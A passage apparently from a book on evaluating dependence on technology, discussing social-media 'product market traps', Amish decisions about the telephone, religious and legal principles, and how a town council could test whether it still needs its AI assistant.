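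People in these experiments left while most of their friends stayed. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) asked more than a thousand American college students what it would be worth to them if everybody left. The students had real money at stake, because the researchers would draw an offer at random and apply it to those whose answers implied that they would accept it. The researchers later explained the experiment to policy makers in *Product market traps in social media* (2026). The table gives average values for four weeks without each platform.

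| Who leaves | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| The user alone | Wants $55 | Wants $47 |
| The user, when others at the university may leave too | Wants $39 | Wants $37 |
| All participants at the university (users' answers) | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |
| All participants at the university (users' and non-users' answers) | Would pay $43 | Would pay $9 |

Students wanted less money to leave if others might leave too, as one would expect of an app people use to follow each other. But the average user would have paid to have everybody leave. Asked directly, 57% of Instagram's users and 33% of TikTok's said they would prefer a world without the platform, compared with 5% for Maps, an app with no social side. Among Instagram users who wished it did not exist, 76% said they stayed mainly for fear of missing out.

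The students' answers are not fully consistent. About 60% of TikTok users put a negative value on having it on campus for the next four weeks, nearly twice the share who would prefer a world without it. Some of them may have wanted a month without TikTok before exams without wanting it gone for good. The students are also unlikely to be typical of older users, and some of the researchers have an interest in the result because they founded a company that organises collective breaks from social media.

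Bursztyn and colleagues call this situation a product market trap. It explains why using a product does not show that someone approves of it. A student who opens Instagram is choosing between using it and being the only one of her friends who doesn't. She cannot choose a campus where nobody uses it. Ruth was in the same position when she got a phone only because all her friends had one.

The finding is also a problem for the critics. These students use the platforms often, yet many judge that everyone would be better off without them. Like the council with its assistant, they want to be rid of the platforms but can't give them up, so their judgement seems intact. It is less clear what they are comparing Instagram with, because hardly any of them have known student life without it, and they may imagine that life as better than it was.

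A person who takes a break alone learns little about what a collective break would be like. In *Measuring Markets for Network Goods*, Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) compared what people would do if a proposed American ban took everyone off TikTok at once with what they would do if they left alone. People valued other social apps substantially more under the ban, presumably because their friends would also be looking for somewhere else to go. So a break taken alone tends to make life without a technology look worse than it would be if everyone stopped.

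### What a few weeks cannot undo

A short break is also biased against the old way of working when people are out of practice. Suppose the councillor who has read summaries for three years goes back to the full files for a month. She is slow and misses things, and she reports that she can't do the job without the assistant. But she has had three years to get used to the assistant and only a month to relearn working without it. The more skill she has lost by depending on the assistant, the more a short trial will favour it.

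A month's break also won't restore Ruth's earlier values if they have changed. Her brother Daniel, who talked himself out of valuing long dinners when his friends stopped having them, might give up his phone for two weeks and find his evenings empty because his friends still wouldn't come to dinner. They would have to give up their phones too, and then relearn how to spend three hours at a table. People who have had a technology since childhood have no earlier habits to go back to, so living without it is new to them.

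### How the Amish decided about the telephone

The Amish, a Christian group in North America known for driving horse-drawn buggies, have done without some technologies for generations, but they do not reject everything new. In *The Riddle of Amish Culture* (1989), the sociologist Donald Kraybill described how they decide what to accept. Each congregation of a few dozen families lives by an *Ordnung*, a mostly unwritten set of rules covering clothes, machinery and much else. Twice a year, before communion, the baptised men and women go over the rules and say whether they agree with them. The bishop and ministers, who are always men, lead the discussion and consult other congregations. The Amish care less about how much work a device would save than about whether it would encourage pride, draw members into the outside world or give neighbours less reason to need each other.

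Amish communities often watch a device in use before they rule on it. Kevin Kelly visited Amish communities and described these trials in *What Technology Wants* (2010). A man who wants a new tool may get his bishop's permission to try it. His neighbours then watch how it affects his family and his dealings with the community. The trial has no fixed length, and he has to be ready to give the tool up.

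Diane Zimmerman Umble's *Holding the Line* (1996) describes how the Amish of Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, ruled on the telephone after some of them had owned one. Several families installed telephones at home in the early 1900s. Members later recalled that two women had gossiped over the line about a third, who was listening in. Around 1910 the church banned telephones from the house, and some families left for a more permissive congregation, partly because of the ban. In the 1930s members asked for a shared telephone for calling a doctor or a vet. Leaders came to accept telephones in small outdoor sheds, where people could make calls without incoming calls interrupting dinner at home.

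The Amish worked out which use of the telephone they valued and which they feared, and moved it outdoors to keep only the first. An Amish man told the writer Howard Rheingold, for a 1999 article in *Wired*, that his people did not want to be the sort who break off a conversation at home to answer a telephone. He said they were concerned with "what kind of person you become when you use it". Because a whole congregation decides together, no family has to be the only one without a telephone, so the Amish also avoid the trap the students were in.

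Baptised members who defy the rules risk being shunned, so some who appear to agree probably want a telephone but keep quiet. A woman who could have one only by losing her family has as much reason as the fox in the fable to persuade herself that she doesn't want it, so her contentment is no better as evidence than Daniel's. The method also works less well for devices that spread quickly. Kelly found Amish workers carrying mobile phones while their churches were still deciding whether to allow them, so even a community organised to avoid the Collingridge dilemma can run into it.

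### Whether non-users know enough

Someone who has never lived with a technology may not know what it is worth. John Stuart Mill proposed in *Utilitarianism* that the better of two pleasures is the one preferred by almost everyone who has experienced both. By that test, neither a lifelong non-user of Instagram nor a student who has never spent a term without it is qualified to compare life with and without it.

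The Lancaster families who gave up their telephones had lived with and without them, and many young Amish people use phones before they are baptised. But people with experience of both lives are rarely a fair sample. Someone who leaves the Amish and buys a smartphone probably already wanted a different life. Mill's test also assumes that trying something doesn't change the judge's values, but using a phone changed Ruth's.

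A non-user's inexperience matters more for some claims than for others. The philosopher Albert Borgmann complains that cyberspace is an escape into a trivial and glamorised reality, and Brey breaks this complaint into parts. One is a factual claim about why people go online, and Brey answers that many go there to look things up or to deal with people from their everyday lives. Another is that authenticity is highly valuable, which a person could defend or dispute without owning a computer.

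When the Council of Torah Sages banned the internet from Jewish homes, it also made a claim that research could test. The rabbis feared that people, especially children, would become addicted and lose the motivation to study Torah. A rabbi who has never been online can ask teachers whether this happens. He is much less likely to guess what a ban would take from people like the ALS patients in Feenberg's study, who could write to each other online about dying. Non-users can therefore judge what a technology has displaced better than what it has made possible.

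The views of non-users who live among users are also hard to interpret. In the student experiment, 83% of those who did not use TikTok would have paid to remove it from campus for four weeks. That is good evidence that other people's use can harm non-users. But some of them may have minded being left out more than they minded TikTok, and they might have joined if their friends had asked.

### Principles older than computers

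Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, a letter setting out Catholic teaching, is about AI. The Vatican's official notice of its release, *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), describes its subject as safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence. Leo signed the letter on 15 May 2026, 135 years to the day after Leo XIII issued *Rerum Novarum*, and the Vatican released it ten days later.

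*Rerum Novarum* applied old teaching to the new industrial economy. Leo XIII argued that a wage could be unjust even if the worker had freely agreed to it, because an employer owed a frugal worker enough to live on. He had not learned this standard from the factories, and he could use it to criticise them. The obligation also holds whatever the employer wants, and Grant thought modern people no longer recognised obligations of that kind. The date suggests that Leo XIV hopes to do for AI what Leo XIII did for industry.

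In October 2026, according to Catholic World News, he told AI scientists that many of the ethical principles for AI are already known. He said people need institutions, especially international ones, to put them into practice. If he is right, societies that depend on AI still know how to judge it, and mainly lack the means to act on what they know.

But people have to interpret an old principle before they can apply it, and users of a technology know things the interpreter needs to know. Leo also said that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight. Suppose an official approves an AI system's recommendations on which prisoners to release, at a rate of four hundred a day. Formally, a human has overseen every case. Anyone who has done the job knows that by late morning she is approving cases without reading them, which a theologian might not guess. But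 an official who could not get through her work without the system has a motive to say that this counts as oversight.

The Catholic Church's teaching on usury shows how hard it can be to tell a better interpretation from a convenient one. For centuries the Church condemned charging interest on loans. As trade grew and more people relied on credit, theologians accepted more reasons why a lender might fairly ask for compensation, such as the profit he had given up. By the nineteenth century, Rome was telling confessors not to trouble penitents who charged the legal rate. Perhaps theologians had understood that lending to a merchant is different from lending to a hungry neighbour, and that the wrong lay in exploiting need, or perhaps a Church full of borrowers and lenders had settled on the reading that suited its members.

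The first explanation has some support, because even a person who never needed credit could see the difference between the merchant and the neighbour. The principle also kept some force, since *Rerum Novarum* itself attacks "rapacious usury". So dependence on credit changed how people applied the old standard without making it useless. The safest approach is probably to let users describe what happens when they work with a system, and to have people who don't depend on it decide whether that satisfies the principle.

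Traditions also disagree with each other, so a council in a town of many faiths could hardly adopt an encyclical as its standard. Its members could still learn from one if they read it themselves. A summary from the assistant would not be an independent check, because it would come from the technology they wanted to judge.

### Checks the council could use

The council whose contract is up for renewal still has members who remember working without the assistant, so it could learn a good deal from a break. It could choose half its committees at random to work without the assistant for six months, ignoring the results from the first two months while members got back into practice. Whole committees should stop together, because a lone member without summaries would fall behind the others. The council would also need to hire clerks for the trial, or it would be measuring the effects of a staff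 shortage.

Before the trial, members should write down what would persuade them to cancel the contract, so that a bad result counts against the assistant. Afterwards, someone who has not used the assistant could compare the committees by how many residents spoke at their meetings and how many problems like the lost Saturday market their members found in the files. The council should give little weight to praise from members who used the assistant throughout, because they, like Nadia, may be repeating what it told them.

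Stallholders do not use the assistant but are affected by its results, and they can say whether the council listened to them. A few councillors from a neighbouring town that kept its clerks could sit in on meetings and point out anything that seems odd. They might notice that nobody ever asks a question that isn't in the notes.

The council could use an older standard, the legal rule that nobody should lose a right without a hearing. In 1723 an English court ordered Cambridge University to restore the degrees of the scholar Richard Bentley because it had taken them away without hearing him. One judge remarked that even God had let Adam answer before expelling him from Eden. The clerk can apply the rule without the assistant's minutes by listing the people whose homes or livelihoods a decision affected and asking them whether they had a chance to speak before the vote.

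The council of the newly built town can apply the same rule, although it has no earlier minutes and no members who remember another way of working. A six-month break would mostly show how badly its members work without an assistant when they have never learned how, so they should spend some time with an older council first. The council that wants to leave its assistant but has lost its clerks can't stop using it everywhere at once. It could start with one small committee and hire a clerk for the trial, who would be the first of the clerks it needs to replace.
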